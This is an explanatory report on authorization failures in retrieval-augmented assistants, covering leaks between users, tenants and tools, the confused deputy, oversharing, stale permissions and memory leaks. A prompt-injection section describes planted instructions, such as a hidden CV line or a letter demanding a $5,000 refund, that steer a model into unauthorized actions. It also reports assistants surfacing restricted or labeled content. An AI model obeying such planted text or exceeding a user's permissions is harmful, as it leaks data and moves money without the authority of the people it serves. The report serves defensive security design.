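# Authorization failures in retrieval-augmented language model systems: leaks between users, tenants and tools

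## What are the three authorization boundaries in a retrieval-augmented system?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of documents before a large language model answers a question. It copies the passages it finds into the model's prompt, the text from which the model produces its answer. Companies use RAG to answer questions about material that is not in any model's training data, such as contracts, support tickets and last week's email. Many of these systems also let the model make tool calls, which are requests that the model writes and other software executes, for instance to look up an order or send a payment.

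A retrieval-augmented system usually serves people with different permissions, and often several organizations, called tenants, whose data must stay separate. An authorization failure occurs when the system gives someone data, or takes an action for them, that their permissions don't allow. This can happen at three boundaries: between users and documents (user-to-data), between organizations (tenant-to-tenant), and between the model and the tools it can call (model-to-tool).

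### Two firms and one assistant

An invented example helps distinguish the boundaries. A software vendor sells one assistant to two firms, Alder and Birch, and keeps both firms' documents in the same search index to limit costs. Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that giving every tenant its own document store and model makes costs grow with the number of tenants, however little each one uses the system.

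Ana, a clerk at Alder, answers customers' letters and may refund an Alder order up to $100, to the card that paid for it. Alder also keeps a pay file with every employee's salary, which only its HR staff may open. Birch has stored a supply contract. The assistant has a refund tool that doesn't enforce the refund rules and can send any sum to any card, for either firm.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

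Authentication establishes who a party is. When Ana types her password and confirms the login on her phone, the system has grounds to treat the session as hers. Authorization is the decision whether she may do a given thing to a given resource. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates the two because success at one does not imply success at the other. An assistant can authenticate Ana correctly and still show her a pay file she isn't allowed to see.

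A request's principal is the person, organization or program in whose name it is made. A program's own identity is called a service account, and it often has broader rights than any single user. Hu and colleagues nevertheless hold that a computer must perform every operation on behalf of a person or organization authorized to perform it. RAG systems make it easy to lose track of who that is.

Administrators commonly record permissions in three ways. An access-control list (ACL) belongs to one resource and names the principals who may read or change it. The pay file's list might name the four people in Alder's HR department. The owner decides this in advance, and the list stands until somebody edits it, so an HR officer who moves to sales keeps her access until somebody removes her. Role-based access control grants permissions to roles instead of individuals. Alder gives the role "HR" its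 permissions and assigns people to it, so when the officer moves, one change removes her access to every HR file.

Attribute-based access control determines whether to allow each request when it is made, based on facts about the requester, the resource, the operation and the circumstances. A rule might permit reading when the requester's department matches the file's department, the requester's employer owns the file, and the request arrives during working hours. Hu and colleagues treat the two older methods as special cases that each use a single attribute, either identity or role.

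RAG systems in practice typically rely on roles, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defenses. In a system shared by Alder and Birch, which both have HR departments, a rule that "HR may read pay files" lets Birch's HR staff see Alder's salaries unless the rule or the role also names the firm.

### One question, from login to answer

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the pipeline into six stages: the sources, indexing, retrieval, assembly of the prompt, generation, and delivery of the response. Indexing happens long before Ana asks anything. A program copies files out of each firm's storage and cuts them into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as units. For each chunk, it then computes an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings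 lie close together.

That indexing program runs under a service account that must be able to read everything anyone might later ask about, including the pay file. The chunks it produces are new objects stored elsewhere, so they lack the pay file's ACL unless the program copies it from Alder's storage. In Arceo and Narsing's proposed design, the indexing step therefore tags each document with its tenant's attributes, and every chunk inherits the tags.

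When Ana logs in, her session carries her identity and, if the vendor has set it up properly, her membership in Alder. She types, "What does our contract say about late deliveries, and can you refund order 1182?" The application receives the query as a request from Ana.

Next, the application sends Ana's words to an embedding model, normally under the application's own key, and gets back a list of numbers. The list doesn't identify Ana, so a Birch employee who typed the same sentence would get the same numbers.

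To search, the application connects to the index with its service account and submits the numbers. The index compares them with the stored chunks and returns the *k* closest, where *k* is a small number that the developer picks, perhaps five. It ranks by relevance, not permission, so if the clearest passage about late deliveries is in Birch's contract, that passage comes first. Ana's identity affects the result only if the application includes it as a search condition or checks the results against it afterwards.

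The application then combines the vendor's instructions, Ana's question and the chosen chunks into one text prompt. Once in the prompt, the chunks no longer have permissions attached that software could enforce. Arceo and Narsing cautiously assume that the model may leak anything in its prompt, so permission checks have to happen before the prompt is assembled.

To handle order 1182, the model writes a tool call with the tool's name, the order number, an amount and a card, and the application executes it. The request again usually goes out under the application's credentials. Arceo and Narsing list this among the standard weaknesses of agents, systems in which a model chooses and makes tool calls over several steps. The agent's credential grants access to the tool, and nobody checks the user's permissions. Finally, the application returns the answer through Ana's session, so she receives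 whatever the earlier steps fetched under the application's credentials.

Ana's identity can be carried further, for example with a delegated token, a credential stating that a program acts for a named user within stated limits. How best to do this for agents is still partly an open question. In a draft NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone. They also put RAG outside the scope of their proposed project, although an assistant like Ana's searches and acts as part of the same task.

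### The check that should refuse

The simplest way to define each boundary is by the authorization check that the software should have made and that would have denied access.

At the user-to-data boundary the question is whether this user may read this document. Ana asks what the warehouse manager earns, and the pay file holds the answer. The file belongs to her own firm and she has logged in correctly, but she does not work in HR, so the check should refuse. Arceo and Narsing write the condition for secure retrieval as a set:

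{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

Here *D* is the whole store, *q* the query, *d* a document, *θ* the relevance threshold, *u* the user and *P* the access policy. The system may return a document only if it is relevant enough and the policy permits this user to have it. Authorization therefore depends on *P*, which is only as accurate as the records behind it. If the pay file on Alder's file server is marked as open to all staff by mistake, the check will work as designed and still let Ana read it.

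The tenant-to-tenant boundary depends on whether the document belongs to the user's organization. Ana's question about late deliveries should never bring up the Birch contract. This check is better kept separate from Alder's own document permissions, even though the formula above puts both in the policy *P*, because different people control them. Alder's HR director can add Ana to the pay file's access list, but nobody at Alder, including its administrator, can give her the Birch contract. The tenant boundary also applies to data that few people would think to write an ACL for. Arceo and Narsing mention conversation history and stored tool results, both of which can carry one tenant's data into another's session.

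At the model-to-tool boundary, the system must check whether this user may make this call, with these arguments and to this destination. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two controls that developers tend to conflate. Capability gating decides which tools the model is offered, while per-call authorization decides whether a specific call may go ahead. Ana is allowed to make refunds, so the model should have the refund tool when she uses the assistant. Per-call authorization should then allow a $60 refund for order 1182 to the card that paid, but block a refund of $5,000 or a $60 refund to another card. Checking the format of the arguments won't catch either bad refund, because an excessive amount or a stranger's card number can still be well formed.

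A model's decision to call a tool should not authorize the call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that the decision is only a proposal, which other software must then allow or deny. According to the review, that software should establish whose authority the call uses, for what task, through which chain of delegation and against which endpoint. Most login systems were built to check much less than this.

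Surapani and colleagues count reading as well as writing among tool calls, which makes sense because many assistants let the model run searches and open files itself. A single event can therefore cross two boundaries and may need more than one label. Suppose the model calls a file-opening tool with the identifier of the Birch contract, and the application runs the call under its service account. The tenant check should have blocked the call because Birch owns the file, and the tool-call check should have blocked it because the argument identified a file Ana had no right to request. Both checks should also block a refund call with a Birch order number.

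Some leaks pass all three checks, because each check looks at one document or one call at a time. Suppose Ana may read each department's headcount and wage bill. The assistant divides the wage bill by the headcount and reports the average salary in a department of one person, so Ana learns that person's salary without opening the pay file. Booth and colleagues invite comment on how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the combination. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation as one of the two main gaps that remain in the field, along with enforcement at the moment of the call. The three boundaries are useful for sorting access failures, but they are a poor guide to what someone can infer from data she was allowed to have.

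### The confused deputy

In the walk-through, Ana started with a clerk's permissions, but by the time of the search the request carried permission to read two firms' files. Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should instead narrow at each handover. When it widens, the result is often what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for a party who lacks it.

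The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977. Hardy worked with the systems of Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it a special right to write to files there. The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found that they allowed the write, and let the output overwrite the billing records.

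Most of the obvious repairs fail, as Hardy shows. The compiler could refuse any output file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler every time a new sensitive file arrived. The code that wrote the output was correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra right. From then on the compiler "serves two masters", with some authority from the user and some from the company, and it had no way to specify which authority a particular write relied on.

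The compiler's right to write in SYSX is an example of ambient authority, meaning rights that a program holds regardless of who is asking and can use just by naming a resource. The assistant's service account is another example. Ana writes the query, but the search runs with the application's rights, so she can cause a leak without intending harm or even knowing that Birch exists. Hardy's remark that correct code can become wrong also applies here. A vendor that builds the assistant for Alder alone can search the index under a service account without endangering any other firm. Once the vendor loads Birch's documents, the same code can leak them to Alder's users.

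An ACL on the billing file would not have helped, though Hardy leaves the reader to show why. As long as the system checks the list for the compiler, and not for the user who chose the file, it gets the wrong result however carefully someone wrote the list. The same is true of an ACL on the Birch contract if the software checks it for the service account.

Tymshare's fix was a command that let the compiler "switch hats" and open a file explicitly under the user's authority. This would have stopped the overwriting, but some programs soon needed more than two sets of authority. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorize its use. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one. A delegated token for Ana works more like switching hats,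 because the application makes the request under her rights, and the request for the Birch contract fails.

### Prompt injection

The Tymshare compiler took instructions only from the person running it, but a language model can also take them from the documents it processes. Prompt injection is text in a document or message that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring assistant to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never uses the system and only writes something that the system will later process.

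David C's title draws a comparison with an older attack on databases, in which input from a web form runs as a command in SQL, the usual database language. Developers can reliably prevent that attack because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, since it receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever remove the risk completely.

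Prompt injection causes authorization failures, but it is not a fourth boundary. Suppose a customer's letter in Alder's index contains an instruction for the assistant to send $5,000 to the letter writer's card. Ana is allowed to read the letter, and it belongs to her firm, so the user and tenant checks correctly let it through. Only the tool-call check can stop the payment, and better document permissions would not help. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes the general case, in which an attacker without high privileges can plant instructions in a low-sensitivity document and the model may carry out operations that nobody authorized.

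Researchers do not agree on what counts as an indirect prompt injection. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, object to definitions that count every instruction found in data as an attack. Ana might keep a to-do list in a file and ask the assistant to work through it, in which case the assistant should follow the instructions in the file. They call something an indirect prompt injection only if the instruction comes from an unauthorized source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. This seems the better definition for judging an event, but it is harder to apply while the system is running, because someone has to know which text caused the model to act. Siu and colleagues offer their method for determining this as an ideal that may have no perfect implementation.

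Mellafe Zuvic argues that when the software checks a call, it makes no difference whether a planted instruction or a tampered model produced it. Sending $5,000 to an unknown card exceeds Ana's rights in either case. The harder case is a letter that prompts a $60 refund, to the card that paid, for an order Ana never mentioned. Ana is entitled to make that refund, so a check on her rights alone would allow it. To stop it, the software would also need some record of what she asked for.

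## How can an assistant show users documents they should not see?

Suppose Ana asks the assistant what the warehouse manager earns, and it answers with a figure from a pay file she should not see. At least four different faults can cause this, and Ana cannot tell from the answer which one did. Fixing one fault often leaves the others in place.

The quickest way to narrow down the possible causes is to check whether Ana can open the pay file directly on Alder's file server. If she can't, the search index is either missing the file's ACL or has an incorrect copy of it. If she can, the index may be working correctly. Somebody may have shared the file too widely, or Ana may be entitled to read it while a separate company rule bars the assistant from processing it.

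### The index has no access list

The indexing program's service account can read everything. If the program stores the text and the embeddings but not the permissions, the search cannot check which documents Ana is allowed to see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the problem partly to the databases that hold embeddings, which were released without the access controls that relational databases had built up over forty years. Early releases of several had no authentication. Storing the text elsewhere does not solve the problem, because the same work cites a 2023 finding that most of a passage's text can be recovered from its embedding. Anyone who can read the index can therefore, in effect, read the documents.

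Newer products can store permissions, but often only as an option. AWS's *Document-level access controls*, the documentation for a managed search service in Amazon's cloud, describes one such option for files from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The developer has to choose support for access control lists (ACLs) when creating the data source, and nobody can turn it on later. A team that builds a prototype on harmless files and then wants to add the HR folder must therefore create a new data source or go without permission checks.

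Ordinary employees can cause the same fault. Microsoft's Agent Builder lets staff make their own small assistants. If an HR officer links the pay file from SharePoint, the file's permissions still apply. But if she uploads the same file from her laptop, its text becomes part of the assistant, and anyone who can use the assistant can get at it. If she builds it for her three colleagues but shares it with everyone in the organization, Ana can see the salaries. A sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that can carry its own restrictions, can prevent this. If the file's label denies Ana the right to extract text, she can't use the assistant at all.

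The fix is to copy each document's permissions into the index along with its text. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how its engineers did this for a customer with highly sensitive files. For each document, the indexing program looks up who can read it in SharePoint, including through permissions inherited from its folder or site. The program replaces names and email addresses with permanent identifiers, because names and company domains can change. It then stores separate lists of permitted users and groups next to the text. When Ana searches, the index returns an entry only if its lists include her identifier or one of her groups.

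Even complete access lists fail if the application misidentifies the user. AWS warns that its service does not authenticate end users and filters by whatever identity the application supplies. An application that sends every query under an HR officer's identity will show every user the results that officer is allowed to see.

Testers can check for a missing ACL by asking the same question twice, once as Ana and once as an HR officer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), discussing one index shared across several code repositories, concludes that identical answers mean the index is "a read path around the permission model". The test needs a file that the server refuses to one of the two people, because an overshared file would produce identical answers even from an index that enforces permissions correctly.

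### The copied list is wrong

A program that copies a file's ACL can still lose it when splitting the file into chunks. In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for developers, one common setup stores only the chunks. The ordinary settings for copying permissions then have no effect, and the developer must map the ACL to every chunk.

Filters differ in how they handle a chunk without an access list. Microsoft warns that its service can't return such a chunk to the right caller, so an HR officer would probably complain about missing results. A custom filter that treats an empty list as "no restrictions" would show the chunk to everyone. That error is worse and harder to notice, since few people complain about extra results.

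The index's copy of the permissions may also leave out some of the original rules. As of the May 2026 preview, Azure's SharePoint indexer ignores links that open a file to everyone in the organization, so some people don't get results they could read in SharePoint. It also ignores SharePoint's information management policies on user access, so if one of those policies is all that keeps Ana out of a file, the index has no record of that restriction.

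An assistant can also rely on outdated permissions. Suppose Ana covers for an HR colleague in July, and the HR director gives her access to the folder containing the pay file. In August the director removes that access. The file server now blocks Ana, but the index still has the July access list, so the assistant can still show her the pay file.

How long this lasts depends on details that an administrator could easily miss. Since the May 2026 preview, Azure's SharePoint indexer has picked up changes to a file's own permissions at its next run. If the file inherits its permissions from a folder, library or site, the indexer misses changes made there even though it keeps running on schedule, and Ana keeps her access until an administrator orders a refresh of permissions. Microsoft's *Use an ADLS Gen2 indexer to ingest permission metadata* describes an even more limited process for files in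 a different Microsoft store. The indexer reads permissions during the first full crawl and when new files arrive. Later changes do not reach the index until somebody triggers an update.

Groups make access easier to revoke. If the director had put Ana in a group called "HR cover", the index would hold the group's identifier instead of Ana's. Software that looks up her groups when she asks a question could then deny her access to the documents as soon as the director removed her from the group, without a change to the index. Microsoft recommends groups partly because they reduce the number of permission updates the index needs.

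Some delay before a revoked permission takes effect may be tolerable. In the project with the highly sensitive files, the indexing program ran on a schedule, and Microsoft's engineers report that the customer accepted a bounded delay. The alternative is to check permissions with the source when the user asks a question. AWS's service does both. It filters documents by the stored lists, then checks the user's current access to each remaining document in SharePoint. A permission change typically takes about two minutes to show. If the live check can't run, the service leaves the document out and reports no error, which protects the pay file but can confuse an HR officer who suddenly gets no results.

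Any product that keeps its own copy of files can apply outdated permissions. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, a white paper that argues for Copilot over its rivals, separates connectors that copy files into a vendor's store from those that fetch each file on demand. Copying creates what the paper calls a "stale permissions window". With the copying connectors for ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise, access reflected SharePoint's permissions as of the last sync. OpenAI describes a copying connector for Microsoft Teams that also copies the membership data needed to enforce permissions and keeps it updated.

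Copilot has had this problem too, although the white paper claims that Copilot helps eliminate such windows. Knostic's *How We Discovered an Attack in Copilot's File Permissions* reports that users could get Copilot to reveal details of a file after they had lost access to it, probably because Copilot registered the change late. Knostic has a reason to publicize such leaks because it sells protection against them, but it also reports that Microsoft has fixed the fault.

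### The file was open to everyone

Now suppose the index holds a complete and current copy of the pay file's ACL, but the ACL gives all staff access because an HR officer saved the file years ago in a folder shared with the whole firm. The search checks Ana against the ACL and correctly lets her through. This is called oversharing, which means the source system gives more people access than the file's owner intended.

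Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's emails, files and chats, is the best-known example. It shows users only what they already have permission to view. That can be a lot, John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, because companies share whole sites with all staff, create public links, and leave group permissions unreviewed for years. In the comedy sketch that prompted the article, an employee asks Copilot to help write her goals for the quarter. It finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests she plan for her job ending in February. Microsoft had described a similar scene at one of its own conferences, asking the audience to imagine that a question about the company's structure brought up a confidential reorganization.

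Microsoft's deployment guidance for Copilot calls oversharing "one of the most common risks organizations encounter" when they introduce the assistant. It explains that Copilot surfaces information users can already access, so overly broad sharing exposes content to a wider audience than intended. The guidance sets out a clean-up in three phases (an optional pilot, deployment and routine operation), during which administrators find and narrow the broad permissions.

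A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ma problem z oversharingiem* seems to see this as partly the customer's problem, saying that many of the data-governance problems around AI did not begin with AI. Microsoft also says Copilot can give secure answers on the condition that the customer's data is "well governed, current, and appropriately shared".

There are good reasons for this view. Alder set the permissions, and only Alder knows whether it meant all staff to see the pay file. An assistant that overrode ACLs based on its own guesses would withhold files that people need for their work. It would also leave the pay file open to anyone browsing the server, whereas correcting the ACL blocks unauthorized access through every program.

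But the difficulty of finding the salary file, as well as the ACL, had kept Ana from reading it. Without an assistant, she would have had to suspect that she had access to the file, guess where it was, and open folders until she found it. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems assume enough friction will deter curious people, and that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". Microsoft concedes in *Governance in the age of AI*, an account of its own experience with Copilot, that "security through obscurity doesn't cut it" because Copilot searches all of the organization's data at once.

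Before the assistant arrived, somebody had to go looking for the pay file. Now an innocent question from Ana about her own pay or her department's budget could bring it up, as Brenda's question about her goals did. The permission is the same, but someone is much more likely to stumble on what it allows.

It is hard to say how much higher. Bargury says that Zenity has seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it, but he gives no count, and Zenity sells tools for policing agents. Comparing how often staff come across misplaced files before and after an assistant is introduced would give better evidence than either side's argument.

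Even so, oversharing seems to be the customer's problem only in the sense that the customer has to correct the ACL. That doesn't make the assistant safe to switch on. A firm may have had a misplaced pay file for years without harm, but this is little evidence that the file will stay harmless in the first week with an assistant. The vendor understands this change in risk better than most customers do, so it is reasonable to expect it to supply tools for finding overshared files as well as a warning that the customer's permissions will apply.

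One Microsoft setting, Restricted Content Discovery, hides a site's files from Copilot's search without changing who may open them. In Microsoft's tests for its May 2026 white paper, Copilot did not find a file on such a site unless the user had recently worked with it or had it open. In effect, the setting makes the files hard to find again while administrators review and correct the permissions. It can't replace that clean-up, because Ana could still open the pay file from the server.

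A stricter setting, Restricted Access Control, admits only named groups to a site. Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise could not reach a file there for a user outside those groups. But Claude Enterprise reported that it had found the file and gave a high-level summary based on search metadata. Blocking a document may therefore not be enough if the search results describe it.

### The assistant ignored a label

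In July, Ana was covering for HR and was entitled to read the pay file. Alder had also labeled the file "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that kept confidential files away from the assistant. Ana could read the file herself, but the assistant was not allowed to put its text in a prompt. If the assistant did so anyway, it would break Alder's rule, even though Ana would learn nothing she couldn't have read on the server.

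This is also an authorization failure, but it is the assistant that lacks permission. A company might restrict the assistant this way because text in a prompt can end up in a summary or draft that the user may then send to someone else. If an outside vendor runs the assistant, the text may also leave the company's systems.

When the rule works, the user gets a refusal. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labeled email about an invented project. Copilot Chat replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Redmond's *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (2026) shows the newer message, which explains that organizational policy kept some relevant content out of the answer.

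The rule did not always work in early 2026. On January 21, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails labeled confidential. Microsoft published service advisory CW1226324 on February 3, attributing the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labeled items in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Items in other folders did not appear to be affected. By February 10, Microsoft was rolling out a fix. TechInformed notes that the public copies of the advisory do not include the date the defect began, the number of organizations affected or the number of emails Copilot processed.

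Copilot summarized drafts and sent messages for the same user who had written them, so the bug did not leak mail between employees, though some headlines made it sound that way. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* is accurate in that the emails did reach Copilot. TechRadar adds that Copilot presumably read entire threads in those folders, including incoming mail, but the user had received that mail too.

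The error occurred because the separate rule about what Copilot may process failed. Better ACLs would not have prevented it, because a check on whether the user may read each email would have correctly let all of these messages through.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros considers the drafts less serious, because nobody else has seen them, but says "a policy is a policy". It criticizes the testing more sharply, because confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items and checking that folder looks like an easy test to run before release.

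Labels go stale in the same way as ACLs. If Alder marks the pay file "Confidential" on Monday, an Azure index that stores labels will not reflect the change until the indexer next runs successfully, according to Microsoft.

A rule made for one product may not apply to another. Microsoft asked Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise to summarize a labeled file that the user was allowed to read. Only Copilot refused, because the data loss prevention (DLP) rule in the test was configured to block Copilot's processing. None of the four opened a file that the user had no access to. But a company that relies on Copilot's DLP rule loses that protection when its staff connect a different assistant.

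### The assistant answers a whole group

In all these cases, only the person who asked saw the answer. Many assistants also answer in shared channels. An HR officer might connect the assistant to such a channel with a delegated token, so that it searches with her access rights. If Ana, who is also in the channel, asks about next year's pay budget, the assistant opens the pay file, which the HR officer is allowed to read, and posts the answer where everyone in the channel can see it.

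Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, retells a similar case from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer connects an agent to a Slack channel, a junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, and the whole channel learns the chief executive's salary. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells the kind of authorization software that the article recommends. The fault is easy to see without relying on a vendor, though. The software checked the financial officer's rights, and other people read the result. (Kolhe also counts EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Copilot, as an instance of unchecked recipients, although the recipient there was an outside attacker.)

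A delegated token does not solve this, because it limits the search to what one person may read. Using the rights of whoever asks would stop Ana's question from reaching the pay file, but then the HR officer could ask about salaries and Ana would see the answer. What matters is who will read it. The condition for secure retrieval given earlier needs one change:

{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*r*, *d*) = permit for every *r* ∈ *R* }

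*R* is the set of everyone who will see the answer, including the person who asked. The remaining documents are those that everyone in *R* may read.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by Microsoft researchers, states this rule most clearly. If Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob and copy Charlie, all three must have access to anything it retrieves. In a shared document, the check covers everyone who can read the document, even if they are not working on it at the time. If a recipient lacks access to a source, an assistant that shows Alice a draft must get her explicit consent to use that source, and one that sends messages by itself must leave it out.

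Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, tested a version of the rule on the long-term memory of a personal assistant that takes part in both private and group conversations. The software labels each remembered fact with the people who were present when it came up, and uses the fact later only if everyone now present is on that list. It labels a summary of several facts with only the people who were present for all of them, so including a private fact in a harmless summary can't reveal that fact to more people.

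Liu tested this on 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories. Retrieval by relevance alone put a forbidden item in 82% of prompts. With the audience check, none of 200,000 prompts contained one. This result is unsurprising because the rule guarantees it as long as the software correctly identifies the people present and every route from memory to the model goes through the check.

More surprisingly, the audience check also improved recall at five, the share of the needed and permitted items that appear among the five retrieved. Recall was 0.30 higher than with retrieval by relevance alone, because forbidden items no longer took up places among the five. Liu had deliberately filled the histories with up to eight similar facts about other people, and the advantage grew with their number, so the gain should be smaller for an assistant with less clutter in its memory.

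The assistant can use only documents that everyone in the audience may read, so adding a reader never enlarges the set of usable documents and often shrinks it. In a channel with forty employees and one contractor, the assistant can use only what the contractor may read. If the software can't tell who is present, Liu's version uses only public items, which is safe but may be nearly useless for questions about a company's own affairs. Giving each person a separate memory would avoid the checks, but Liu points out that the assistant could then no longer remind Bob in private of something he had heard in a group.

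The rule limits the assistant most when the reader is outside the company. Suppose a customer writes to ask when an order will arrive. The customer has no permission to open any of Alder's files, including the delivery record that contains the answer. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from helping Ana with the letters that make up most of her job. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation for models trained further on company documents. If one participant comes from outside, the system may have to use a general public model instead.

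Consent avoids this problem, since Ana can decide that the customer may know the delivery date. But it also replaces a software check with the judgment of a busy clerk. Bhatt and colleagues themselves show that an instruction planted in an incoming email can make the assistant hide a confidential figure in an innocent-looking draft, which the user then approves. Consent therefore protects confidential information much better if the assistant names a source and asks before using it than if it only asks Ana to approve the finished letter.

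In a channel, the assistant could answer from the documents that every member may read and send the rest privately to whoever asked. That would keep much of its usefulness, at least for the person asking. Neither this nor the intersection rule protects against people who join later. If Ana joins the HR channel in September and can scroll back to July, she will read answers that the assistant checked against the permissions of July's members.

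## How does one customer's data reach another customer?

Nobody at Alder can give Ana permission to read Birch's supply contract, so if its text reaches her, something has failed. A leak between tenants is therefore easier to judge than a leak inside one firm, but it isn't easier to prevent, because the vendor runs several components for both firms. Besides the search index, text from the contract may end up in a cache of past answers, the assistant's long-term memory, a code sandbox, a connector to another product or the vendor's logs. A tenant check on one of these doesn't protect the others.

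### The search index and the files behind it

The application searches both firms' chunks under a service account that can read all of them. A condition on each search, such as "tenant = Alder", keeps the Birch contract out of Ana's results. The contract can leak if a developer leaves the condition out of any search. For example, the chat window may apply it while a newer button for finding similar documents queries the index directly, without it. The condition also fails if the application takes the firm's name from the request, which a user can alter, instead of from the login session. Ana will also see the contract if the indexing program tagged it as Alder's, even when every search applies the condition correctly.

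Users can also reach a document without a search. Most assistants let them preview a source or attach a stored file, which the application then fetches directly. In June 2026, the security company Zafran disclosed four flaws, together named DifyTap, in Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications. One of them let attackers preview documents that other tenants had uploaded, SecurityWeek reports.

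Zafran researchers Ido Shani and Gal Zaban, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), say that three of the four flaws had a cross-tenant effect on Dify's cloud service. The fourth stayed within one tenant. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41950* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, a logged-in user could read a colleague's uploaded file by supplying the file's identifier in a chat request. This flaw is a failure at the user-to-data boundary, and OSV rates its severity 6.0 out of 10. Dify fixed it in version 1.14.0.

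*Dify flaws expose cross-tenant AI data, Zafran says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Zafran counted more than a million applications built on Dify and tens of thousands of Dify installations reachable from the internet. Neither figure measures how many customers were exposed to one another, because a firm that runs its own copy of Dify for its own staff has no other tenant to leak to.

### A cache of past answers

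Calling a model costs money and takes time, so some applications store answers and reuse them. A semantic cache compares the embedding of a new question with those of old ones and, if an old question is close enough in meaning, returns its stored answer.

Suppose a buyer at Birch asks on Monday, "What does our contract say about late deliveries?" The application searches Birch's documents, gives the right answer and stores it. On Tuesday Ana types the same question. The embedding of her question is identical to the buyer's, so the application finds a match and shows her Birch's terms. It never searches the index, so it never applies the tenant condition there.

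Ana may not realize anything is wrong, because the answer seems to be about Alder's contract. She could then quote Birch's penalty terms to one of Alder's suppliers.

The vendor can prevent this by recording a tenant with every stored answer and looking for matches only within the same tenant. Inside Alder, this restriction is not enough, because a similar question from Ana would match an HR officer's cached answer about salaries. The cache would also need to record which documents each answer drew on, so that the application can check whether Ana may currently read all of them. With this check, the application can reuse cached answers for fewer questions. Answers drawn only from the vendor's public help pages can go to everyone.

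### Long-term memory

Many assistants save notes from past conversations and search them for relevant facts later. If the Birch buyer once discussed the contract, the assistant may have noted that the supplier owes 2% for each week of delay. If all users' notes are stored together, Ana's question about late deliveries can retrieve that note, even if the contract itself stayed in Birch's part of the index.

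*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes MemLeak, a study in which Mudgal and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of disclosure. In experiments with synthetic users, a search of pooled memory returned entries belonging to other users. Mudgal and colleagues tested three repairs, each of which could block the leak by itself: storing each user's entries separately, filtering the search by each entry's recorded owner, and checking who owned the results before they reached the model.

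In real products, the three repairs are likely to fail in different ways. A divided store still protects Birch when a developer forgets to filter a search, but it fails if the software opens the wrong part. The filter and the check on results both rely on the ownership record, so an entry with the wrong owner gets past both. But the check on results can catch entries from an unfiltered search. A vendor could reasonably use two of the three. Because its users were synthetic, the study establishes a cause and some repairs but provides little evidence about how many products on the market pool their memory.

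The general requirement is that a search of memory may return only entries that the person asking currently has permission to see. Lin and colleagues call this principal-scoped retrieval, and it applies the earlier condition for secure retrieval to memory.

The condition covers single entries. For summaries, Lin and colleagues require a separate check that takes account of every entry summarized. Suppose the assistant saves space by merging notes from both firms into one that reads, "Supply contracts usually charge 2% a week for late delivery." The merged note names neither firm but reveals Birch's terms. Under Liu's rule for summaries of group conversations, nobody could read this note, because nobody was present for both facts.

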